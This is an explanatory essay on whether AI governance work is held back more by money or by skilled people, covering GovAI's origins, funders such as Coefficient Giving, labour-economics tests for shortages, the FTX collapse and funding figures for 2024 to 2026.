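# Money and people in AI governance: which is scarcer, which skills are needed, and how they are taught

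## AI governance work and who does it

AI governance means the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of studying, proposing and implementing them. People in the field draft bills, advise ministers, poll the public about AI, and check whether AI companies follow their published safety policies. Many of the organisations that employ them want to grow, but it is an open question whether they lack money or people who could do the jobs. The answer affects which remedies would help, what newcomers should learn, and who should teach them.

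### What the term covers

Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began at Oxford University, did much to define the term "AI governance". In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, Dafoe (2022) uses the term descriptively for whatever policies, norms, laws and institutions shape AI, and normatively for the hope that these lead to effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive decisions. Governance in this sense includes decisions made outside government, such as an AI lab's choice of which research to publish and which to withhold.

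*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for what was then a very new field, distinguishes safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, from governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety research, while governance work includes working out whether the company must prove that the training worked, to whom, and what happens if it didn't.

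Governance work and technical work overlap, though. AI companies run technical tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. In a study at GovAI, summarised in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Luca Righetti combined historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting to work out what such test results imply about the danger to the public. He estimated that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar middle estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. Regulators need such estimates to decide how capable a model may be before extra safeguards apply, and producing them requires an understanding of both the tests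 and the policy. The field therefore hires some technical people as well, and any count of "governance people" depends on which of them it includes.

Dafoe's 2018 agenda dealt only with extreme risks, such as war between great powers, AI-enabled totalitarianism, or AI systems that escape human control. Many people in AI governance work on other problems, including algorithmic discrimination and the treatment of workers. By 2022 Dafoe was arguing for one inclusive field, on the grounds that the research and policy work for different kinds of risk often overlaps. But much of the early writing about careers and talent comes from people who work on extreme risks, and it describes their part of the field better than the whole.

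### A few people in Oxford

That corner began around 2016. Two years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Then AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Dafoe was then at Yale, studying war and peace between great powers. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he used to end conversations about AI by telling friends not to worry, since machines still lost to humans at Go. He had also planned to put off working on AI until he had tenure. After AlphaGo, he got in touch with Bostrom instead.

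When the interview came out in May 2018, almost a dozen people worked at the Oxford centre. The field had few mentors, no conference of its own, and no single paper that gave newcomers an overview. When Robert Wiblin asked how people could enter the field, Dafoe said that it partly involved emailing someone, and he named a colleague to contact.

*Fireside Chat*, a conversation between GovAI staff members Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel that seems to date from 2020, illustrates what this meant for the people who did get in. The advice they settled on for their past selves was to get really lucky. Garfinkel had studied physics and philosophy and was considering a career in the philosophy of physics when Dafoe went looking for researchers. He became a research assistant and held a second job for about a year. He recalls that the selection process was not very competitive because so few people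 were interested. Years later, his highest qualification was still an undergraduate degree in an unrelated subject. Anderljung had worked in management consulting and spent a year running a charity in Sweden, and he applied to GovAI because he thought he could help with operations and recruitment.

GovAI offered ten three-month research fellowships a year. Anderljung knew of similar openings at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, and of junior roles at DeepMind and OpenAI, but thought there were "probably fewer than a dozen a year". That makes about twenty entry-level places a year worldwide. This figure relies on one person's spoken guess and covers only the part of the field concerned with AI's long-term effects. Anderljung urged people to look more widely, for instance at the ethics and policy teams that Microsoft and Facebook were building.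 But he did GovAI's recruiting, so he would have known of most of the openings.

Garfinkel thought that at least a few dozen people should be working on the long-term questions. The field was already close to that number, but he thought it lacked people who could say clearly what the problem was. That took a grasp of machine learning and of the existing arguments, plus a talent for conceptual analysis, and he could think of few people who had all three. Newcomers were badly placed to help because much of the thinking was in unpublished documents, so they sensibly picked narrower topics. GovAI drew many of its early staff from the effective altruism movement. Among committed members of that movement who focused on the long term, Garfinkel would have been happy to see about one in five working on AI, and he suspected the true share was over half.

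GovAI is much larger now, with 60 people listed on its *Team* page. Around half have research posts, and the rest handle work such as hiring, fellowships, finance and events. It took in more than 70 fellows in 2025. Garfinkel is its executive director.

### Employers and their money

GovAI is a research institute funded by philanthropy. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before, with about 60% going to staff. The main donors it names are Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and governance. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on trends in AI, also depends on donors. Its *Funders* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

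When an institute like this gets a smaller grant than it hoped for, it hires fewer researchers. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought, a small research nonprofit, asked for $2.4 million to continue at its existing size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. It told donors that extra money would let it hire more researchers, including senior ones. A fundraising appeal can be expected to present money as the obstacle, and this one assumes that good researchers are available to hire, which is the point in dispute.

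Think tanks do similar research but aim it more directly at decisions that officials are about to make. Examples include CSET and the RAND Corporation in the United States and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Their income is often a mixture of grants, government contracts and gifts from companies, and some of it is restricted to particular projects. A think tank can therefore have money but be unable to spend any of it on an AI post.

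Advocacy groups campaign, and some go to court. Philanthropists fund much of this work too, though not always the same ones who fund GovAI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes a pool of money from 17 funders that supported 60 organisations in 27 countries that year. More than half were social and environmental justice organisations. Such a group may have several campaigns besides AI, and may not be able to pay anyone to work on AI full time.

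Taxes fund government bodies, and politicians set their budgets in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has £66 million for 2025/26. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the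 American one, and says the British institute has more than three times the staff.

Getting more public money takes time. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the next fiscal year, which officials at its parent agency presented in June 2026. The House had already drafted its own figures for the agency as a whole, but the two chambers had yet to reconcile their versions. A separate House bill offered $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the real need was closer to $100 million. A public body can stay short of money for years even when nearly everyone involved agrees that it should have more, and donors have little influence over this. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing about CAISI that the experts it needs could easily earn more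 in the private sector, FedScoop reported. More money would help CAISI hire them, but partly by raising pay for scarce people.

AI companies pay their governance staff from revenue or investors' capital. Dafoe now leads this work at Google DeepMind. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his team covers the company's framework for handling extreme risks, advice on norms and regulation, and planning for what more powerful AI might bring. He called the team "quite small" and said it was hiring for several positions. Google could clearly afford a bigger one. A team like this may be small because managers chose to spend the money elsewhere or because it can't fill its vacancies, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

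The last group of employers is companies that use AI in their business but have little to do with frontier research. A bank that scores borrowers with AI, or a company that uses it to screen job applicants, needs staff who keep records, check the systems for bias and make sure the firm obeys the law. The EU's AI Act classifies both uses as high-risk. These companies fund their compliance teams from revenue, not foundation grants, and the budgets tend to follow legal obligations because managers want to avoid fines.

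AI companies can spend far more than public bodies. LawAI (2026), a research institute that studies AI and law, points to reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a pay package of €190 million, more than the annual budget of the British institute, of CAISI or of the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. The comparison is a little unfair, since such packages usually run over several years and go to people who build AI, not people who write rules for it. But the government bodies need some of the same technical experts to test models.

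People also move between these employers. Jade Leung helped to found GovAI, worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the British institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. GovAI lists former colleagues and other affiliates at Google DeepMind, RAND, several universities and Longview Philanthropy, which is one of its funders. A grant-funded institute may train someone for two years and then lose them to a company whose salary it can't match. This could count as a shortage of money or of people, depending on how one defines the terms.

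### Who acts on the answer

If money is the obstacle, a donor with a million dollars can give it to an institute that has good candidates but can't afford to hire them. If there are no good candidates, the same gift may go unspent or pay for a weak hire. The donor would do better to fund training, or to help employers offer enough to attract people from other careers.

Students face a harder choice than donors because they can't spread their risk in the same way. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that entering the field was risky for someone in a traditional discipline but in other ways safe, because expertise was in such great demand. Wiblin expected demand to outrun the supply of trained people, and Dafoe agreed. About two years later, Anderljung counted very few entry-level places. Both can be true, because officials and executives may badly want advice on AI without anyone having funded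 a job to provide it. A student who believes that people are scarce therefore needs to know which people, and whether they include beginners.

Universities have the most to lose from misjudging the job market, because they move slowly. A new master's degree takes years to design, approve and staff, and its first graduates look for work even later. If employers lack lawyers who understand AI, a general course in AI ethics won't supply them. And if most of the jobs depend on grants from a few foundations, even well-trained graduates could find that nobody has the money to hire them.

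## What it means to be limited by money or by people

An institute may report that it can't find people because nobody suitable exists, because suitable people want more than it pays, or because its senior staff have no time to train anyone. The terms "limited by money" and "limited by people" therefore need definitions that distinguish these cases.

### The next recruit and the next dollar

Economists treat an organisation's output as a function of its inputs. For a research institute, this can be written as Q = f(L, M), where Q is the useful work it produces, L is the number of suitable staff, and M is the money it has for everything else, such as data, travel and outside experts. Hiring decisions depend on how much Q rises with one more suitable person and how much it rises with one more dollar. The first amount divided by the second is the most the institute should pay to hire that person.

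Suppose a research institute could produce three more good reports a year by adding a researcher, or one more by spending another $100,000 on other things. The researcher is then worth $300,000 to the institute. If the researcher costs $150,000 in salary, taxes and office space, the institute has a talent constraint, because a suitable person would do more for it than the same sum in cash. If another $100,000 would itself add three reports, the researcher is worth only $100,000, less than the $150,000 cost, and the institute has a funding constraint. Benjamin Todd gave nearly the same test in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which defines a cause as short of a type of talent if adding a paid worker who has it would achieve much more than adding funding equal to the salary.

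An institute with a queue of good candidates can hire another researcher for $150,000 at any time, so a researcher can't stay worth much more to it than that. A lasting gap between what a researcher is worth and what they cost means that money isn't leading to hires. *Talent vs funding constraints*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and has had to turn away several talented people who wrote to ask for work.

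A high dollar value for a recruit can, however, reflect how little an organization would gain from more money. If the institute in the example had run out of good uses for cash, so that another $100,000 added only half a report, it should be willing to pay $600,000 for the same researcher, even though the researcher would be no better than before.

### When the problem is pay

Hiring one more person can cost much more than that person's salary. Suppose an institute pays each of its 20 staff $120,000 and can attract a twenty-first only at $130,000. If only the new recruit gets the higher rate, the hire costs $130,000. If the institute must raise everyone's pay to match, it also spends $10,000 more on each of the existing staff, a total of $200,000, and the hire costs $330,000.

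Suppose the recruit's work would be worth $250,000 a year. The managers would hire at $130,000, but having to raise everyone's pay brings the cost to $330,000, which is $80,000 more than the work is worth. So they leave the post open, keep advertising it at $120,000, and say there is a talent shortage, even though a suitable person would come for another $10,000. If the work were worth $400,000, the institute should raise everyone's pay, and if it couldn't find the $330,000, its problem would be money.

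The effect grows with the size of the staff. In a 2018 post about misunderstandings of the term "talent gap", 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that has to raise everyone's salary by 10% to hire an eleventh. The new hire then costs about double the old salary. On the figures above, an organisation with 60 staff would spend $730,000 on its next recruit.

Economists have long been suspicious of talk about shortages. When there was alarm in the United States in the 1950s about a lack of scientists, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* in what sense such a shortage could exist. The blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages* quotes a passage by Alchian and Arrow on the "servant shortage" of the Second World War. Households that could no longer afford servants'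 wages found it more convenient to say that there weren't enough servants. Vipul Naik raised the same suspicion about charities. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises his view that these organisations might simply not pay enough, although there are considerations on the other side.

*An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a critical essay, raises the possibility that an organisation that can't afford to raise salaries is just short of funding, in which case the two constraints might not be distinct. This is a good point about a single employer, since a high enough salary will nearly always attract someone. But that person usually leaves another employer. If three institutes and a ministry all want the same dozen people, higher pay moves those people around without increasing their number. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S.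 Engineering in a Global Economy"*, mention work by the economist Austan Goolsbee, who asked whether government spending on research mostly benefited scientists by driving up their salaries. A vacancy can therefore be a pay problem for one institute and still reflect a shortage across the field.

Higher pay also has limits as a way to recruit. 80,000 Hours pointed out that some candidates don't care much about money, and that a high salary can attract people who want the job for the wrong reasons. One reader added that small organisations suffer when a large one raises its starting salaries, because applicants then expect the same everywhere. Another replied that employers may also harm recruitment if they tacitly agree to hold pay down.

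### Why the two margins can stay apart

Some people who work on AI safety object to all talk of constraints. They argue that more money and more people each produce more research and policy work. In a factory where every part must pass through one slow machine, by contrast, speeding up the other machines achieves nothing. If recruits are worth far more than they cost, funders should move money from research grants into training and recruitment until the last dollar does as much good in one as in the other. Extra money and extra people should therefore be close in value, and anyone who is sure that the field is short of people, or of money, needs evidence for that claim.

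I think we can grant that neither input is a hard limit.

The marginal test doesn't need one, because it only compares what a person and a sum of money would each add. The claim about funders is more serious, but it assumes that funders can tell how much each would add and that money spent on training soon produces recruits.

*Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) notes that the supply of scientists and engineers responds little to demand in the short run, because increasing it requires more people to complete degrees. Freeman had already built this delay into what economists call a cobweb model. When pay rises, more students choose the subject, but they graduate a few years later, when employers may want fewer of them. Pay then falls, fewer students choose the subject, and the next shortage begins.

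Petroleum engineering in the United States is an extreme example. After hiring few engineers for decades, oil companies suddenly wanted many and raised starting pay. Freeman and Salzman report that the number of graduates began to climb within two to three years, and by 2015 was five times as high as a decade earlier. The two leading departments, both in Texas, saw the danger and tried to limit enrollment, but other universities took the students instead. The country ended up with more graduates than the industry was hiring, just as the oil price fell.

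How long a gap lasts therefore depends on the skill. According to a summary on CSET's website, the economist David Autor told the news site Tech Brew that most AI tools don't take years to learn, whereas a surgeon or nuclear engineer needs five to ten years of training. AI governance probably includes both kinds of skill. A good lawyer might learn enough about language models in a few months, but nobody can gain ten years' experience of getting bills through a legislature that quickly, whatever the salary.

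Supervisors can also be scarce, even when money and applicants are not. Suppose an institute has five experienced researchers who can each supervise two newcomers, so it can take ten. An eleventh would add little, however talented, and so would another $100,000, until one of the newcomers has learned enough to supervise. 80,000 Hours reported that several organisations in its 2018 survey described themselves as short of neither funding nor skills, and suggested that limited management capacity might be holding them back. It also described the opposite case, an organisation with a simple plan that needs many expensive specialists and lacks both the specialists and the money.

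Todd's 2015 essay offers another reason, which is that funders can't easily trust researchers who don't care about the subject. If a funder paid ordinary computer scientists who were unconcerned about the dangers of AI to study those dangers, the funder would struggle to tell good progress from bad, and the researchers would struggle to guess which questions mattered. Todd concluded that only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring for such work, and that once they run out, extra money achieves much less. Governance research is often just as hard to monitor. But Todd called the argument especially uncertain, and employers who insist on shared values cause some of the shortage themselves by shrinking their pool of candidates.

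### Talent gaps, skill gaps and vetting

Much of the vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In 2015 its best-known career advice was "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Todd thought too many people were doing this. He argued that the movement had begun by asking where to send money, so it had naturally found problems that money could solve.

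AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Two research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay for safety research but thought there weren't enough researchers. He thought higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. He relied heavily on conversations with funders and the heads of organisations, who knew their own vacancies well but had less reason to notice the candidates they had overlooked.

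Todd also gave arguments against his own view. Anyone can fill a funding gap, since one person's dollar is as good as another's, while only a few people can fill any particular talent gap. The benefit of an extra dollar is also easier to measure.

Surveys then seemed to support him, since leaders of effective altruist organisations said they would give up very large donations to keep a recent recruit. Readers wondered why the same organisations hired so slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) answered that rapid hiring makes a team harder to coordinate, and that new projects are usually advised to hire slowly. 80,000 Hours later added that hiring rounds are slow, costly and risky, so keeping someone can be worth more than finding someone new. The marginal test is about the value of the next recruit, which asking about the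 last one will tend to overstate.

Other critics thought the idea was too general. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from May 2018, argued that the gaps vary so much between causes that a single verdict for the whole movement is misleading. That November, 80,000 Hours largely agreed, writing that fields usually lack specific skills and rarely lack "talent" in general. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understood safety, people who could run small non-profits, and two kinds of policy specialist. The first was a researcher who can turn vague concerns into clear questions, an ability Garfinkel found very rare at GovAI. The second was someone who knows and cares about AI and has enough policy experience to hold an influential government post.

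This helps to explain why people can hear about a talent gap and still fail to find work. An employer that normally accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants will still reject most of them if it becomes three times as keen to hire. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* is a first-person account of applying for about 25 jobs, each of which drew hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. These numbers don't show how many of the candidates could do the job. One reader of the 2018 post observed that Walmart's acceptance rate in Washington was about 2.6%.

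People also disagreed about the definition. 80,000 Hours sometimes called an organisation talent constrained if someone who could take an important job there would contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. On that definition, whether an organisation is talent constrained depends partly on what the candidate could earn elsewhere, since someone who could never earn much would nearly always do more good in the job. Another reader proposed a simpler definition, that an organisation is talent constrained when it can't easily hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. This is the closest to ordinary usage, and it means an employer has to address salary before calling itself talent constrained.

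In *EA is vetting-constrained*, published in March, Alfrink (2019) pointed out that the movement had billions of dollars, plenty of able people looking for work, and by his estimate at least 10 to 20 young organisations that could have used both. He suspected that funders lacked the staff to judge these organisations and therefore backed groups they already knew. Grantmakers who replied only partly agreed. One, who managed a fund for building the movement, had time to spare because fewer applications had arrived than expected. He said the fund needed more good projects and people to mentor them. Another, from Open Philanthropy, said that the obvious grants had already been made and each new one took more work, often because a team had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it. A third blamed the shortage of senior experts with time to give an opinion. All three described a shortage of attention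 from experienced people, which more donations or new graduates would not directly fix.

### How economists recognise a shortage

Labour economists judge shortages by employers' behaviour more than by their statements. If employers want more people than they can find, they compete for them, and pay rises faster than in comparable jobs. Vacancies also stay open for a long time, and few qualified people are unemployed. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, described a labour shortage as unfilled vacancies that last until pay catches up. This can take years if demand keeps moving. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, applied this idea to engineers, for whom demand had risen sharply. Employers such as GovAI are growing fast, so a similar shortage in AI governance would not be surprising.

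Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) used these signs to check popular warnings of a shortage in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* They found no evidence of the high earnings that a shortage should produce. Unemployment among chemists and among people with recent doctorates in mathematics and biomedicine had generally risen or levelled off during the 1990s while national unemployment fell, which looked more like a surplus.

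They also separated unmet demand from unmet need. A country may need more good schoolteachers than it has, but no extra teachers will appear unless someone offers more jobs or better pay. Unmet demand, by contrast, tends to correct itself because rising pay draws people in. The distinction matters for AI governance because a claim that the world needs ten times as many people working on it may be true even if no one is offering the jobs or pay to attract them.

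The best model for testing such claims comes from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Murdick's *The U.S. AI Workforce* defines that workforce as 54 occupations whose members have the skills to design, develop or deploy AI systems. It combines census records with official job projections and vacancy data, then examines how employment and pay changed between 2015 and 2019 in several key occupations.

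The results differed sharply by occupation. For computer and information research scientists, CSET judged that demand probably exceeded supply. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* reports that employment in that occupation grew by 73% in the four years and average pay by 27%, four times as fast as the national average. For software developers and data scientists, universities seemed to be responding to demand, and for project managers and user experience designers there was no notable gap. Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn't Mean There's a Skills Gap* (2021) summarized the results as showing little evidence of a massive, urgent skills gap. CSET was more cautious, because the data could show only where a shortage was more or less likely. An earlier report, CSET's *US AI Workforce*, had stated without qualification that the United States had a shortage of AI talent.

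*U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021) similarly reports, from interviews with ten companies, that top scientists with doctorates were much harder to recruit than other technical staff. The companies could easily find software developers, but had trouble finding "exceptional" ones. The researchers acknowledged that ten interviews can't represent an industry, but the remark suggests how a company can have plenty of applicants and still complain of a shortage.

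Diana Gehlhaus, one of the researchers, also distinguished true skills shortages from local ones in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill. In a true shortage, too few people anywhere have the skill, often because it takes years to learn. In a local shortage, skilled people exist elsewhere but one employer or region can't find them, perhaps because the pay is below the market rate, the hiring process is poor, or the job requires an unusually specific mix of experience. Training more people is a slow and expensive way to fix a local shortage when a better salary or a shorter list of requirements would be enough.

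CSET's data stop in 2019, before the boom in generative AI, and its findings concern AI jobs at large. Its AI workforce came to 14 million people, about 9% of everyone employed in the United States, and included sales engineers and purchasing agents. It also included compliance officers, but CSET counted one who checks a bank's AI for bias the same as one who had never dealt with AI. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) cites growth in job listings and a survey in which the salaries of AI professionals rose by 10% to 13% between 2021 and 2022 as evidence of strong demand, but that evidence is mainly about people who build AI.

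Nobody can apply the test directly to AI governance, because official statistics don't treat it as an occupation. Pay is also a weaker signal there than in industry, because civil service scales and grant budgets hold salaries down even when posts stay empty. Flat pay therefore wouldn't prove that people are plentiful. Better evidence would be how long posts stay open and what happens when an employer raises its offer.

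## How much money there is and where it comes from

Foundations publish many of their grants, so the supply of money is easier to trace than the supply of people. But funders usually report a single total for AI safety that combines governance with technical research, so governance received only part of most of the totals below.

### Too few good grants, 2015 to 2021

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began making AI governance grants in about 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the programme, explained its aims in 2020 in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. His example of success was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its 27,000 nuclear weapons. The study made a strong impression on two senators, whose bill put hundreds of millions of dollars into securing and dismantling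 the weapons.

It was much harder to know what to fund for AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser called this uncertainty about whether the effect would be good or bad "sign uncertainty". In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also had a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value would fall to 10 units, or one for every $100,000, and a funder with better options would turn it down.

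The programme therefore paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for scholarships and career advice, and for training and advice for officials. It backed only a few specific aims, such as better ways to check that advanced AI systems are reliable. It gave grants to GovAI, CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

A year later, Muehlhauser wrote more bluntly in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that Open Philanthropy had struggled from the start to find enough high-return governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. He wanted to fund people who gave great weight to the distant future, but guessed that there were only a few thousand of them in the world and thought very few had the right skills and experience. Most of his grants had gone to people who didn't share this outlook. But he couldn't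 pay many more such people without knowing which goals they should pursue, and hundreds of hours of discussion with the field's veterans had produced very little agreement. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. It was also hard to define research questions that an outsider could usefully answer.

This is good evidence that a lack of money did not hold back Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, but weaker evidence that the field was short of capable people. Open Philanthropy made only the grants it expected to do enough good per dollar, and kept the rest of its money for later or for other causes. So a good lawyer with a sensible project could have failed to get a grant even while the funder had plenty to spend.

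### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the field gained a second large funder and lost it within nine months. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February. By August it had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, including governance projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

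Some nonprofits had planned around promised grants that never arrived, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Others had the money but couldn't safely spend it, because bankruptcy law allows creditors to recover some payments made shortly before a collapse. Many organisations funded after 11 August faced having to return their grants.

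FTX's collapse also hurt people who had never dealt with the company. Some had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations while money seemed plentiful, and now had to compete for grants from the remaining funders, who could be choosier. An organisation that was looking for staff in the summer might have been short of money by Christmas, although the number of skilled people in the field hadn't changed.

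### Growth from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to what it calls technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and is on track for over $1 billion that year. The 2025 total was more than three times the $105 million predicted by *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis that fitted a straight line to the funder's past giving. Coefficient Giving does not list governance separately, and it is unclear how much policy work the totals include.

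Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026) gave a similar figure in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Muehlhauser thought a lack of grantmakers was preventing even more grants, though several readers disputed that.

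AI is also taking a larger share of Coefficient Giving's giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI. Smith (2026) puts the likely total for 2026 at $2 billion in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and about half of that would go to AI.

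However, a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant for October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of that amount and so is probably the first instalment. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. If many of the other grants are also spread over several years, organisations will receive well under $1 billion in 2026.

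The biggest grants go to technical work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions. Governance grants on the public record are far smaller. GovAI received $2.5 million (Open Philanthropy, *GovAI general support 2024*) and, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI*, about $3 million more in February 2025, which was about a quarter of its spending that year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the GovAI grants came before the surge of 2026. Coefficient Giving also seems to want more policy work. Its governance team issued its first open request for proposals, on six subjects (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), and in 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington.

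*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, compares Coefficient Giving with other funders. The seven with the highest expected giving in 2026 are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Muehlhauser's post |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the total for January to June |
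| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from its early grants and overall plans |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | First grant round |

These add up to about $535 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with Coefficient Giving's share falling from three-quarters to a little over half. The totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The digest also lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million, probably because they count different programmes. Chuzeville, whose forecast is discussed below, uses a stricter definition of AI safety and estimates funding for the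 whole field at only $220 million in 2025.

None of these totals counts governance funding separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, is clearly interested in governance, since Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the fund's 89 recommended grantees based on their websites and found that 86% of the money went to AI, but that category covers both a group that drafts liability law and one that studies neural networks.

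Most of the growth comes from donors who have funded the field for years. *AI safety funder bulletin* observes that the fame of AI has not yet brought in many new ones. The large exception is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put the foundation's planned stake in the company at more than $100 billion. Its first grant programme offered $50 million for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. A later programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people. Some of this could pay for governance research, but governance isn't a named priority. Groups that want to criticise OpenAI may also hesitate to apply, because the foundation's wealth depends on the company's value.

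### Depending on one funder

An institute that gets most of its budget from one donor may have to close if that donor stops giving. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* describes a $423,500 "exit grant" in July 2024 to a right-leaning Washington think tank for its research and advocacy on AI safety. An exit grant is a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other support. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives conservative policy groups as an example of organisations that could do useful work but might not suit Good Ventures, though this may not be why the think tank's grant was its last.

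The same essay explains why policy groups in particular need a mixture of donors. A charity that delivers medicine can use anyone's money, but a think tank's donors affect who will listen to it. Legislators may be less willing to read a report because of who paid for it. A group working on European policy benefits from European donors, and one on the political right from conservative donors.

Many grantees therefore want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Suppose an institute needs $2 million a year and won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures. If it raises $600,000 elsewhere, it can accept only $600,000 from Good Ventures and must run on $1.2 million, even if Good Ventures is willing to pay the rest. Each extra dollar from someone else allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This is one reason Coefficient Giving estimates that it can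 offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Coefficient Giving has a reason to estimate high because it is trying to attract donors, but the arithmetic of the limit is sound.

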